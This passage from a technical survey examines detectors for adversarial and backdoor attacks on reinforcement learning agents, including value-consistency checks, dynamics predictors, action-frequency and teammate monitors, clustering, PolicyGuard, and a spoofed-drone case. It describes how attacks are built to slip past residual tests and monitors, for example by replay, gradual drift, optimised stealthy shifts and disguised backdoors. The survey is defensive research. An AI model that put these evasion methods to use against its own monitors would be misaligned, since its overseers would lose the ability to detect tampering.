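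An attacker can also attack only a fraction ν of the time. Genuine readings then lower the average drift, and the condition becomes νΦ > 2(1 + γ)ε. If the attacker is active a quarter of the time, Φ must exceed 1.52. In the example with a drift of 0.45, the guarantee no longer holds if the attacker is active less than about 84% of the time. The proof uses the same ν for every pair, but an attacker might act only in certain states. Each pair's average depends on the share of visits to that pair that the attacker forged.

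Another of their theorems shows that if an attack starts after the detector does, each average still has the same limit as if the attack had been there all along, because the clean steps at the beginning make up an ever smaller share of it. In practice, detection could take a very long time. Suppose the critic is accurate and the agent has visited a pair 10,000 times before the attack. With a drift of 0.45, forged visits would have to make up 42% of the total to bring the average above 0.19, which takes about 7,300 of them. CUSUM avoids this delay because its sum can't fall below zero, however long the clean period was. Restarting the averages from time to time would also help, although each restart discards evidence.

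### Is the condition necessary?

Rani and Franceschetti state that the information advantage condition is both necessary and sufficient. Their proof supports only sufficiency, because Φ is a minimum over all pairs, whereas the detector raises its alarm on the maximum.

If an attacker models one pair perfectly and another badly, with drifts of 0 and 5, then Φ is 0 and the condition fails. The detector will still catch this attack as long as the agent keeps visiting the badly modelled pair. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the average deviation at that pair approaches a value of at least 5 − 0.19 = 4.81, about 25 times the threshold. In general, a drift above 2(1 + γ)ε at one regularly visited pair is enough for detection.

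A smaller drift can sometimes cause an alarm. The factor of 2 allows for the worst case, in which the critic's errors hide as much of the drift as possible. If the critic is accurate at the pair in question and at the states that follow it, a drift just above 0.19 will cause an alarm.

Using the minimum lets the theorem cover any policy, including one that avoids the pairs the attacker models badly, because a large drift at every pair ensures detection wherever the agent goes. But the condition is extremely strict, because with more pairs the attacker is more likely to have at least one almost right. If the drifts at 33 pairs were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the smallest would typically be about 0.03 in size and the largest about 2.3. A designer who relied on Φ would therefore mistake many detectable attacks for undetectable ones.

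An earlier version of the work, *Detection of Man-in-the-Middle Attacks in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2023), avoids the mismatch by giving a lower bound on the largest average deviation, which is the quantity the detector tests. The bound depends on a measure of the error in the attacker's model, multiplied by γ times the standard deviation of the true values across states. If all states had the same value, this product would be zero, and the values could not be used to identify which states the attacker had made up.

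The 2023 version also calls its condition necessary and sufficient, but the proof doesn't establish that it is necessary. The proof shows only that the largest deviation must be at least a certain size. The deviation could be larger, so an attack may still cause an alarm when the condition fails.

The 2023 detector is also harder to use, because its threshold depends on an estimate of the attacker's modelling error, which the defender would have to guess. The 2026 version's threshold depends only on γ and the critic's error. The 2023 detector also compares the largest signed deviation with the threshold, although the theorems concern absolute values. Because the sign is reversed, it would detect only pairs where the outcome was worse than predicted. The 2026 version corrects this.

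### How much the agent has to learn

Rani and Franceschetti tested the 2026 detector on a random walk with 11 positions, numbered −5 to 5. The agent tries to step left, stay or step right. It lands where it intended 60% of the time, one position off in either direction 30% of the time, and two positions off 10% of the time. The reward is 5 at position 0 and falls by 1 with each position away from it, to 0 at the ends. The discount factor is 0.4. The agent learned its Q function with plain Q-learning, which updates one Q-value after each step. The attacker built its model by counting how often each transition occurred.

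In one demonstration, the agent trained for five episodes of 1,000 steps and the attacker watched for one episode. Without an attack, the largest average deviation stayed below the threshold. Under attack it settled above the threshold, as the theory predicts when the agent has the information advantage. Rani and Franceschetti don't report Φ for this run, so we can't conclude from the alarm that the information advantage condition held. A large drift at just one of the walk's 33 state-action pairs would have been enough to raise the alarm.

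They then varied both learning times and ran 1,000 trials for each combination. A nearly straight line separated the combinations where the agent usually detected the attack from those where it usually didn't. The learning time the agent needs therefore grows in proportion to the time the attacker spends watching.

This agrees with their theory. When the attacker estimates probabilities by counting, the attacker's errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations. Watching four times as long halves the drift, so the agent has to halve its error to keep up. The error of a good learning algorithm also shrinks with the square root of the training time, so the agent needs four times as much training. An attacker who watches for months without interfering could therefore force the agent to train for months too, or accept weaker protection.

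The constant of proportionality depends heavily on the discount factor. According to Rani and Franceschetti, the required training time grows as

t_agent ∝ t_attacker × (1 + γ)² / (1 − γ)³

The fraction is about 9 at γ = 0.4, the value used in the simulation, and about 4 million at γ = 0.99, a common choice for agents that plan ahead. At γ = 0.4, a reward five steps away counts for 1% of its full value, compared with 95% at γ = 0.99, so the simulated agent hardly looks ahead. The straight line in the simulation is therefore weak evidence about whether enough training would be practical for a drone or a power-grid controller.

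The formula could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. It treats differences in value between states as fixed, but in some tasks these differences grow as γ approaches 1. The attacker's modelling mistakes then cause larger drifts, and the agent can use a less accurate critic.

On the other hand, the cube in the formula assumes a more efficient learning algorithm than the one in the simulation. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* that the number of samples plain Q-learning needs can grow with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), because the algorithm tends to overestimate values. At γ = 0.99, the extra power multiplies the training time by another 100. Some other algorithms need only the cube, including one that learns a model of the environment and a version of Q-learning with less random variation in its updates.

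The simulated agent also used a learning rate of 1/n at the nth update of each Q-value. For learning rates of this kind, Li and colleagues list an upper limit on learning time, taken from earlier work, that contains a factor of 2^(1/(1 − γ)). This factor is about 3 at γ = 0.4 and about 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99. Learning may be much faster than this limit, but a designer who wants a long planning horizon should use a different learning rate.

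Rani and Franceschetti also state that no detection algorithm can improve on a training time proportional to the attacker's. Their proof assumes that reliable detection requires the agent's error to satisfy the information advantage condition, which is the condition for their own detector, so the result doesn't rule out a better detector of another type. For example, a detector that counts transitions could flag made-up states that occur too often, even if their values are exactly right.

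### From the theorems to a real system

The detector needs a finite list of states, small enough for the agent to visit each relevant pair many times. A drone whose network reads twelve continuous numbers will almost never see the same input twice, so the detector would have nothing to average. Grouping similar inputs would solve this problem, but inputs in one group can have different true values, and those differences would add to the critic's error. Rani and Franceschetti leave continuous states and neural-network critics to future work.

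The theorems describe what happens to a pair's average as the number of visits to that pair goes to infinity, but even in a small system the agent may visit few of the pairs. In the random walk, an agent that always chose the action it rated highest would visit at most 11 of the 33 pairs, because it would take only one action in each position. The detector can ignore the other pairs, but it would never find mistakes that the attacker made there.

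The guarantees also don't specify how many steps are needed before an alarm can be trusted. As a rough estimate, if single deviations have a standard deviation of 2, a pair must be visited 1,600 times to reduce the standard deviation of its average to 0.05, well below the threshold of 0.19 in the earlier example. With eleven equally visited pairs, that would take 17,600 steps, or almost half an hour at ten decisions per second.

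The theorems allow reward noise with infinite variance, which makes them more general than most results of this kind. But with such noise, averages can converge much more slowly than in this calculation, and an occasional huge value can distort an average for a long time.

If the detector tests too early, it again has many chances to raise a false alarm, now across pairs as well as steps. If each of 33 unsettled averages had an independent 1% chance of being above the threshold, at least one would be above it 28% of the time. The detector discards pairs with too few visits for this reason, but Rani and Franceschetti don't specify how many visits are enough.

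Setting the threshold also requires a reliable upper limit on the critic's error, which the agent can't measure directly because it doesn't know the true values. Rani and Franceschetti note that an overestimate is enough and suggest getting one by resampling the agent's data. An overestimate still protects against false alarms, but it makes attacks harder to detect. If the real error is 0.1 and the designer assumes 0.5, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 0.19 to 0.95, and the attack with a drift of 0.45 never triggers an alarm.

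The attacker doesn't have to stay hidden forever, and the theorems don't limit how much damage it can do before the averages settle. For a machine that can crash within seconds, a running sum with a known average delay is more useful than a guarantee that takes effect after half an hour, even if the running sum misses some of the weaker attacks.

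## What other signals can be checked across steps?

A value-consistency check needs a critic and usually a live reward. Detectors that monitor observations or actions need neither, although most must be trained on clean runs to recognise normal behaviour.

A signal as simple as the change from one observation to the next can reveal an attack that is not detectable in single observations. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) describes an attack on a simulated agent that decides each hour how much to charge or discharge a building's battery. The attack could shift most readings by at most 3% of their range, yet it raised electricity consumption by almost 10%. A statistical test on the year's observations did not detect it, because the attacked observations differed less from the clean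 ones than random halves of the clean data differed from each other. When the same test compared the sizes of the hour-to-hour changes, it clearly separated attacked from clean data. The attack had computed each hour's shift separately, so successive shifts were inconsistent with each other.

A real defender would find this harder. Broda-Milian and colleagues had the true readings for the same year, but a defender has only past ones, and a new electric car can also change a building's consumption. For the readings that varied most, about 98% of the hourly changes under attack were within the normal range, so a few hours of data would rarely expose the attack. An attacker who shifted a reading by the same amount every hour would leave the hourly changes unchanged except for one jump at the start.

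### Predicting the next observation

A learned dynamics model, usually a neural network trained on clean runs, predicts the next state. The detector's score is the size of the prediction error, so it leaves out the part of each change that the agent should expect. The next-state predictor in the lander benchmark works this way. The clean runs have to include a wide range of actions. Otherwise the model will predict badly whenever the agent does something unusual, even if nobody has tampered with its inputs.

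The model predicts each observation from the previous one, which the attacker may already have forged. If the attacker shifts a reported position by a further 5 centimetres at each step, the position is 5 metres off after 100 steps, but each prediction error includes only the 5 centimetres added at that step. Replaying recorded observations can also produce prediction errors of normal size, except at the step where the recording starts.

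Camera images add the problem that most prediction errors don't matter. A cloud in the wrong place could cause a larger error than an attack. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, therefore compared actions instead of pixels. Their network predicts the current frame from several earlier frames and the actions taken since. The agent's policy π then runs on both the observed frame x and the predicted frame x̂, and the detector computes

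score = | π(x) − π(x̂) |₁

This score is the feature-squeezing score with a predicted frame in place of the squeezed copy. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent can continue its task by acting on the predicted frame.

The predictor learned from 1,000,000 clean frames per Atari game, about 18 hours of play at 15 frames a second. The agent chose a random action 30% of the time while these frames were recorded. In tests on five games, Lin and colleagues attacked half of the steps and counted only attacks that changed the agent's action. Visual foresight generally had better precision and recall than feature squeezing and two other per-input detectors. Its score still distinguished attacked frames from clean ones after 200 attacked frames in a row. Lin and colleagues argue that earlier attacked frames do little harm to the prediction because the attacker designed the perturbations to fool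 the policy, not the predictor. Their attacker did not know that the predictor existed.

Some attacks defeat visual foresight even without that knowledge. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, rebuilt the defence and tested it against universal perturbations. A universal attack computes a perturbation in advance from a recorded episode and adds it to every later input, whereas FGSM computes a new one for each input. UAP-S and UAP-O search for a small pattern that changes the agent's action on most recorded inputs. UAP-S uses a different pattern for each of the four frames in an input, while UAP-O uses the same pattern for all four. OSFW(U) averages the gradients from many recorded inputs and shifts each pixel by the full ε in the resulting direction.

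The table gives average scores over ten episodes at ε = 0.01. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

| Attack | Pong, no defence | Pong, visual foresight | Freeway, no defence | Freeway, visual foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 |
| FGSM | −21.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 32.6 |
| UAP-S | −21.0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 22.9 |
| UAP-O | −19.8 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 25.8 |
| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0.5 | 20.9 |

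In Pong, visual foresight fully restored the agent's score under FGSM but didn't improve it under OSFW(U). It helped against OSFW(U) in Freeway, but at ε = 0.05 the Freeway score was zero with or without it.

A fixed pattern also appears in the earlier frames, so the predictor may copy it into the predicted frame. The policy would then make the same mistake on both frames, and the detector's score would stay low. This can't be the whole explanation, because UAP-O also adds a fixed pattern and the defence worked better against it. The game scores don't show whether the detector missed OSFW(U) or caught it and then supplied predicted frames that were too poor for the policy to play well.

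### Residual tests and a general forecaster

Engineers often know the equations that govern a machine, so they don't need to learn a dynamics model. An observer uses the equations to keep a running estimate of the machine's state. It predicts each sensor reading, then corrects the estimate by some fraction of the residual, which is the difference between the reading and the prediction. The drone's Kalman filter is an observer that sets this fraction based on the expected noise.

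An observer corrects only part of the difference between its estimate and each measurement, so earlier differences affect its residuals for longer than they affect a one-step predictor's. In the simplest case, the observer tracks only position and corrects a fifth of the difference at each step. A drift of 5 centimetres per step then leads to an average residual of 25 centimetres, compared with 5 centimetres for a one-step predictor.

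Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026), in *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, use the standard test, which combines the residuals z from all sensors into one score:

g = zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z

Here Σ is the covariance of the residuals in normal operation, so g is a squared Mahalanobis distance computed on residuals instead of network features. With three sensors and a target false-alarm rate of 0.5% of steps, the threshold is 12.8.

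An attacker who has a copy of the observer can keep this score nearly normal. At each step, the attacker calculates how far the forged readings have moved the operator's estimate and adds a matching error to the next readings. The readings then agree with the predictions, even when both are badly wrong. The attacker also adds a small push in the direction that will do the most damage by the end of the attack, and only this push appears in the residual. Anand and colleagues derive the best push for a given increase in the alarm rate. In their three-sensor example, it would raise the rate from 0.5% to only about 0.9% of steps. Panda's optimised attack on the drone's filter also kept the residuals small while the position error grew.

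Anand and colleagues add a second detector that gets its predictions from TimesFM instead. TimesFM is a general forecasting network that Google trained on billions of data points from many fields. It predicts a sensor's next reading from the previous 50 readings without any training on the machine, and the detector applies the same test to the prediction errors. The detector needs only 51 steps of clean data to fill its history and 20 more to estimate Σ.

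One test compared the two detectors on a simulated mass on a spring with three noisy sensors. With no attack, the TimesFM detector raised false alarms at 0.5% of time steps, compared with 2.8% for the observer-based detector, whose threshold should also have given 0.5%. When the attacker replayed a recording, the observer-based detector raised alarms at only three steps, while the TimesFM detector kept raising them and also detected the attack designed to evade the observer. Tests on a simulated power grid with 34 sensors gave similar results, although the TimesFM detector raised somewhat more false alarms than intended.

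The 0.5% false-alarm rate may not hold for other systems. Twenty steps are very few for estimating the covariance matrix Σ. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the uncertainty in Σ alone would raise the expected false-alarm rate above 2%.

The replay test was also unusual. The recording was 21 steps long, about the time the mass takes to complete one oscillation, so the replayed readings should at first have been close to the true ones. This may be why neither detector reacted during the first 20 steps. The power-grid recording lasted only 11 steps, or 0.22 seconds, and the attacker played it in a loop. A forecaster is more likely to detect a loop that short than a long recording of normal operation.

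Some of the sustained alarms may also come from the detector's own rules. After an alarm, it stops adding readings to its history to keep forged data out. The next forecast then relies on old data, which can set off another alarm.

TimesFM forecasts each sensor separately. If an attacker changes one sensor's readings smoothly, the forecasts for that sensor may remain accurate even though its readings no longer agree with those of the other sensors. An observer that models how the sensors relate to each other can detect the disagreement, unless the attacker forges all the sensors' readings consistently.

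Anand and colleagues also searched for attacks that would evade both detectors, using a single sensor. Over ten runs, the average error the attacker could cause in the operator's estimate fell from 0.637 to 0.007. The search ran for only 20 iterations, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

### Frequencies of successive actions

An agent's actions also follow patterns. A Pong agent moving its paddle up will usually keep moving it up for several steps, and an attack that keeps changing the agent's decisions can disrupt this pattern. Tekgul and Marchal built the Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD³) to detect such disruptions. It needs only the sequence of actions, not observations, rewards or a model of the game.

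AD³ first records 12 clean episodes and calculates how often each action follows each other action. It then runs 24 more clean episodes to measure how far a normal episode departs from this profile. During operation, it updates the same frequencies for the current episode and computes the KL divergence between them and the profile. It raises an alarm only if the divergence stays above the threshold for most of a long window (in Pong, 90% of 200 steps).

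Suppose that after an "up" move, the agent normally repeats "up" 90% of the time and switches to "down" 10% of the time. If an attack makes both equally likely, the divergence is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits. But frequencies are unreliable early in an episode. After ten "up" moves, a normal agent will have switched three or more times in about 7% of episodes, and three switches give a divergence of 0.22 bits. AD³ therefore ignores the first 400 steps in Pong. With the 200-step window added, the earliest alarm comes about 40 seconds into the game, which is early enough to quit Pong before losing but would be too late for a drone heading towards an obstacle.

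Tekgul and Marchal tested five attacks on three types of agent at ε = 0.01, with ten episodes for each combination. In Pong, AD³ caught every attacked episode and raised no false alarms. It did the same in 12 of 15 combinations in Freeway, but in the other three it caught only 50–80% of attacked episodes, because those attacks had changed few of the agent's actions, sometimes only 20–30% in an episode. In Breakout, an attacked agent could lose within 112 steps, so AD³ had to decide after 60 steps, before the frequencies had settled. In the worst Breakout combination, it caught 20% of attacked episodes, and only 20% of its alarms were correct.

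These figures may be somewhat optimistic, since Tekgul and Marchal chose the settings for each game and agent that gave the best detection results. They designed AD³ for attacks that continue throughout an episode. They acknowledge that an attacker could evade it by perturbing fewer steps, though this would do less damage, or by changing a few decisions to lead the agent into a chosen state.

Replaying recorded observations, for however long, should also leave AD³'s signal unchanged. The agent responds normally to the recording, so its actions follow each other with their usual frequencies. The actions are wrong for the true situation, but AD³ doesn't monitor that.

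### Predicting a teammate's actions

In a team, other agents may be able to observe that situation. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let each agent check its teammates. A recurrent network uses the agent's own observations so far to estimate the probability of each action that a given teammate could take next. For the action a that the teammate actually takes, the score at that step is

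z = log [ p(a) / p(most likely action) ]

The score z is zero if the teammate takes the action the network predicts is most likely, and negative otherwise. If the most likely action has a probability of 0.95 and the teammate takes one with a probability of 0.01, z is −4.6. If the network assigns all actions the same probability, z is zero whatever the teammate does, so a prediction this uncertain can't cause an alarm. The detector averages z over a window or over the whole episode so far and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold.

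This arrangement can detect some attacks that look normal to the victim. If an attacker replays old observations to one robot, that robot's actions will fit the recording, but its teammates can compare them with what is happening now. The same check applies whether the attacker forges the victim's observations or overwrites its actions, because the teammates see the result in both cases.

The networks were trained on 20,000 clean episodes after the team's training had finished, so they would need retraining if any agent's policy later changed. The number of predictors also grows quickly with team size, reaching 90 for ten agents that all check each other.

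Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in two StarCraft battles, a game of tag and a game in which five agents gather food on a grid. AUROC over whole episodes was 0.979–1.0 when the attacker chose the victim's actions directly. When the attacker perturbed the victim's observations, it was 0.999 in both battles, 0.960 in tag and 0.873 in the food game. In the larger battle, the detector needed fewer than ten steps on average to catch either attack, with almost no false alarms. Relative to the length of the game, detection took longer in tag, because the first few actions are almost random and reveal little.

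Kazari and colleagues then designed the most damaging attack they could against their own detector. Their attacker knows every teammate's predictions and thresholds. It tries to minimise the team's reward while keeping the expected average score at or above the threshold β for every teammate at every step. This problem is too hard to solve directly, because each average depends on many earlier actions. They replaced the separate limits with one limit per teammate on the discounted total:

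expected value of [ z₁ + γz₂ + γ²z₃ + … ] ≥ β / (1 − γ)

The right-hand side is what the total would be if z equalled β at every step. Kazari and colleagues prove that every attack that meets the original limits also meets this looser one, so the worst attack under the looser limit is at least as damaging as any attack under the original limits.

To find it, they train the attacker by reinforcement learning with the reward

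−(team reward) + λ₁z⁽¹⁾ + λ₂z⁽²⁾ + …

where each teammate has its own score z and weight λ. A high λ makes the attacker more cautious. In principle, the exact solution tells the defender the most harm that such an attack can do. In practice, the training finds only an approximate solution, so a better attacker might do more. The limits also apply to expected scores, and even an attack that meets them can cross the threshold in some episodes.

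In both battles and in tag, attacks that were harder to detect did less damage, because the victim had to behave more like its normal self. The food-gathering game was an exception. Kazari and colleagues trained an attack there that did as much damage as one with no limits, but the detector caught it only about 20% of the time. They suggest this may be because agents whose observations have little in common can't predict each other well, and because a small change in one agent's behaviour can ruin the result in a task that depends on precise cooperation.

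The score also requires a finite list of actions. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the network would have to predict a probability density instead, and the detector would need a rule for how large a deviation from the expected angle is suspicious.

### Clusters of normal transitions

Majadas, García and Fernández (2024), in *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning*, examine the state, action, next state and reward of each transition together. They record about 25,000 clean transitions and group them by similarity into up to 1,024 clusters. A new transition's score is its distance from the nearest cluster centre. The method only checks whether something similar has happened before, without making predictions as a dynamics model does.

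A maze of nine squares illustrates the advantage over a per-input detector. The agent moves up from the bottom row to the middle square, but the attacker reports that it is in the top row. Either square is a normal place for the agent to be, but the agent can't get from the bottom row to the top row in one move.

Majadas and colleagues describe their task as change-point detection, which means finding the moment when a data stream starts to behave differently. But their rule tests one transition at a time and raises an alarm as soon as a distance exceeds the threshold, without accumulating evidence as CUSUM does. Accumulating evidence would probably help, because the distances in their plots rise clearly after an attack begins once they are averaged over 1,000 transitions.

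The threshold for each cluster is the average distance of its members from its centre. Many clean transitions, often nearly half, are further out than that, so this rule should cause many false alarms except in a simple grid world, where there are so few possible transitions that each can have its own cluster. With this threshold, the reported accuracy against five versions of four attacks was 0.84–1.00 in the grid world, 0.69–0.86 for balancing a pole on a cart and 0.61–0.80 for driving a car up a hill. Majadas and colleagues don't give the matching false-alarm rates. They also tried a range of thresholds, and with 1,024 clusters the AUROC was above 0.8 for every attack in the grid world and the pole task, but lower for some attacks in the car task.

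Part of the difficulty with the car may come from the distance formula, which adds squared differences without rescaling them. The car's speed never exceeds 0.07, while its actions are numbered 0, 1 and 2. A forged change of 0.025 in speed is large for the car but hardly affects the distance.

Some of the alarms that Majadas and colleagues count as false may still be useful. One attack pushes the agent into unfamiliar states and then stops. The agent's later transitions are genuine but unlike anything in the clean data, so the detector keeps raising alarms. An operator would probably want to know that the agent was still in unfamiliar states, even though the attack was over.

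A gradual drift can evade the method if each forged transition is close to a normal one, and so can a replay.

### The episode so far

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) uses a much longer history to detect backdoors. Guo and Huang call their method step-level because it scores each step separately, but each score depends on all the states and actions since the episode began, up to a cap of 200 steps in their experiments.

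PolicyGuard uses a recurrent network that reads the states and actions in order and produces a code at each step summarising the episode so far. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance with each prediction, then learns to predict the episode's final reward from these codes. The variance grows as the input moves away from the training data, and PolicyGuard uses this variance, not the predicted reward, as its score. It therefore needs rewards for training but not during operation. The training data were 20,000 episodes from a trusted environment where no trigger appeared.

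The model also needs complete episodes, but during operation the current one is unfinished. PolicyGuard completes it with the later steps of recorded reference runs. It repeats this with many different runs, at least 64 for the best results, and averages the middle half of the variances. The recurrent network processes steps in order, so the added steps can't change the code for the current step. They affect only a second part of the model, which compares whole episodes.

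In the tests, the trigger was a small patch of pixels in three Atari games and a sequence of moves by the opponent in four two-player games. Guo and Huang also tested hard-coded backdoors, in which ordinary program code switches to a second, failing policy when the trigger appears. The table gives average AUROC over single steps. STRIP is a detector from image classification that uses the policy's action probabilities. SHINE is an earlier backdoor defence that must wait for the episode to end.

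| Detector | Pixel trigger, learned | Opponent trigger, learned | Pixel trigger, hard-coded | Opponent trigger, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.900 | not applicable | 0.482 | not applicable |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |

STRIP, which uses no history, did better on backdoors that the policy learned from a pixel trigger, probably because the patch is visible in a single frame. It did no better than chance when the backdoor was in separate code, since the policy network itself was then clean. PolicyGuard monitors what the agent does, so the backdoor's location makes little difference.

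Guo and Huang tested only the first four steps after each trigger, because their backdoored agents usually needed at least seven harmful steps in a row to fail. A correct alarm in those steps would leave time to intervene. Against a more recent backdoor attack, PolicyGuard caught 75% of backdoored steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, but it also flagged about 10% of clean steps. At 15 decisions a second, that is more than one false alarm every second.

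If errors were independent, a rule that waits for three alarms in four steps would flag about 0.4% of clean four-step windows and still catch about 74% of the attacks in Pong. But neighbouring scores share almost all of their history, so their errors are probably far from independent.

Guo and Huang prove that backdoored steps have higher expected variance than clean ones. The proof assumes that the codes for backdoored steps are further from the training data, which is almost the same as assuming that the detector works. The assumption could fail for a backdoor that uses only actions the agent often takes in similar situations.

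They tried to train such a backdoor in two of the two-player games by adding just enough noise to the agent's normal actions for the variance to match that of clean steps. When they poisoned up to 40% of the training, the agent didn't learn the backdoor. With more poisoning, it learned the backdoor but played worse without the trigger, and the variance rose well above normal. The attack failed because of how the agent learned, so an attacker could hard-code the same disguised actions instead, provided they were still harmful enough to make the agent lose.

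## Do value checks catch attacks that other detectors miss?

Value checks might catch attacks that other detectors miss, but no direct comparison has shown it. The most relevant evidence is from a simulated drone that Panda attacked through its satellite positions. Several detectors that use data from earlier steps hardly reacted to the most harmful attacks, while the drone's TD errors did change. Panda did not build a detector from those errors, so nobody knows how often one would have raised a correct alarm, or how early.

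### What each monitor on the drone receives

The drone's position filter sends its estimates of position and velocity to the learned policy and the flight controller. The policy uses them to choose a desired velocity, and the controller compares that velocity with the estimated one and sets the drone's tilt and thrust to close the gap. A false satellite fix therefore leads the policy to choose the wrong velocity and gives the controller a wrong estimate of the drone's current velocity.

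Panda placed seven detectors at two points. Four work on the filter's residuals: the filter's own consistency test, a CUSUM, another statistical test and a recurrent neural network. Three work on the estimated flight path: two recurrent networks that learned what normal flights look like, and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data. None receives the drone's true position.

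The attacks that were easiest to detect did the least damage. When the false shift followed a regular wave, the drone still completed 59% of its missions, and the recurrent flight-path detectors raised an alarm in nearly every flight. With a simple additive shift, the drone completed 45% of its missions, and the attack set off alarms in 30–40% of flights. The two attacks that Panda optimised to do harm while passing the filter's test cut mission success from about 98% to 28–29%. The recurrent flight-path detectors raised alarms in only 10–15% of these flights, and the support vector machine in about 20%. Panda gives no alarm rates for clean flights. The residual detectors, including CUSUM, had AUROCs of 0.50–0.56 over windows of data.

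Sequence-based detectors can therefore fail too. CUSUM, for example, can only add up differences in its input. All four residual detectors process the same signal, and the optimised attacks failed the filter's test on close to 5% of satellite fixes, the rate that Panda treats as normal.

An attack can be harmful and hard to detect because harm and detectability depend on different things. The filter's test measures the size of a residual relative to the expected noise. The harm depends on how much a shift changes the position estimate, how the estimate changes the policy's inputs, and how those inputs change the command. Panda proves that if clean fixes pass the test with some margin, and if this chain of effects influences the expected reward at all, some small shift lowers that reward and still passes. The theorem guarantees only that the loss is above zero, and the evidence that it can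 be large comes from the simulations.

### What the TD errors showed

Panda computed the TD error at every step and averaged the signed errors over each flight. In clean flights, the averages cluster tightly around zero. Under both optimised attacks, they spread out and shift downwards, so the drone's rewards tended to fall short of the critic's predictions. Single-step errors overlap heavily between clean and attacked flights. Panda gives no AUROC, alarm threshold, false-alarm rate or detection delay for the TD errors, and presents them as a possible additional signal, not as a deployable detector.

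Some downward shift was almost certain, because Panda selected the attacks based on how much they reduced the drone's reward. An attack that lowers the reward also lowers the discounted sum of TD errors over a whole flight. Panda plots plain averages instead of discounted sums, but an attack that lowers one should usually lower the other.

Much of the shift could also come from collisions. The reward penalises them, and they were far more common under the optimised attacks. Suppose a flight lasts 100 steps, clean errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty for a collision at the last step is 50 larger than the critic predicted. The flight's average error falls by 0.5, which is five times the standard deviation of a clean average if the errors are independent. But the other 99 errors are unchanged, so the AUROC over single steps would be only 0.505. The averages would then shift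 while the single errors overlapped, as in Panda's results, even if the errors were normal until the crash. Averages that stop some time before each collision would show whether the errors changed earlier, but Panda doesn't report any.

The TD errors also contained information that the other detectors lacked, because the reward uses the true distance to the nearest obstacle, while the policy's inputs contain the distance implied by the estimated position. Anyone with both distances could detect the spoofing by subtracting one from the other, without a critic. A fair comparison would give the true distance to every detector or to none.

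On a real drone, a radar or a camera might supply that distance. A value check would then work mainly because of the extra sensor. The critic could still help judge how much a mismatch matters, since a two-metre error is more dangerous beside another aircraft than in open sky.

Panda optimised the attacks against the filter's test but not against the check on TD errors, so comparing the two favours the TD-error check. However, Panda did not optimise the attacks against the flight-path detectors either, and those still raised few alarms.

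The results are also hard to compare because Panda reports the residual detectors' AUROCs over windows, but the TD errors' AUROCs over single steps and whole flights. Averaging over a flight can help any detector whose scores contain some evidence of an attack. If window scores were independent and normally distributed, a residual detector with an AUROC of 0.56 on one window would reach about 0.75 on a flight of 20 windows. Some of the TD errors' apparent advantage may therefore come from averaging over a longer period.

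Panda took the idea of monitoring TD errors from earlier work on training. Under fixed spoofing, the policy that Panda and colleagues trained to keep its TD errors similar completed 99–100% of its missions, compared with 20–24% for the best of the other robustly trained policies. That experiment didn't test whether monitoring TD errors can detect attacks. It also doesn't show how much keeping TD errors similar improved the results, because the gradual exposure to stronger perturbations may have helped.

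### The closest comparisons so far

No published study appears to have run a value check and a per-input detector on the same attacks. Wang and colleagues at Intel, Yahja and colleagues with DeepADMR, and Rani and Franceschetti all tested a value check without comparing it with another detector. Panda's support vector machine would count as a per-input detector if it scored single states, but Panda doesn't say what the machine takes as input.

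*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents UBOOD, a detector that measures how uncertain the agent's value estimate, Q(s, a), is. This uncertainty tends to be higher where training data were sparse. UBOOD scores each state-action pair separately and doesn't compare values across successive steps, so it couldn't detect that two familiar states had appeared in an impossible order.

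In tests by Lin and colleagues, visual foresight generally did better than three per-input methods on the same attacks. They counted only attacks that changed the agent's action. If they treated frames from unsuccessful attacks as clean, a detector that correctly flagged those frames would have lost precision. That would favour methods that compare actions, such as visual foresight and feature squeezing.

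Tekgul and colleagues tested visual foresight and the action-frequency detector AD³ on the same five attacks in Pong. The agent with visual foresight lost every game under two of the attacks, while the agent with AD³ lost none. But an alarm from AD³ ended the game before the agent could lose, whereas the agent with visual foresight kept playing with predicted frames, so its losses don't show that visual foresight failed to raise an alarm.

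*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports a much broader comparison of 15 detectors in six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies per task. The main results cover four faults, not deliberate attacks: sensor noise, missing readings, a sudden shift in all readings and a stuck actuator. Nearly all the detectors flagged about 5% of clean steps, so their detection delays are easier to compare than in most studies.

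| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | Average delay (steps) | Typical computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | One state | 0.827 | 53.1 | 0.04 microseconds |
| Autoencoder | One state | 0.861 | 30.7 | 0.6 microseconds |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviations of states | 0.740 | 182.5 | 2.6 microseconds |
| DEXTER | Statistics of a window | 0.905 | 46.4 | 18,400 microseconds |
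| Next-state predictor | One transition | 0.917 | 12.5 | 222 microseconds |
| ACTI | Transitions, averaged over 20 steps | 0.958 | 11.1 | 1.7 microseconds |

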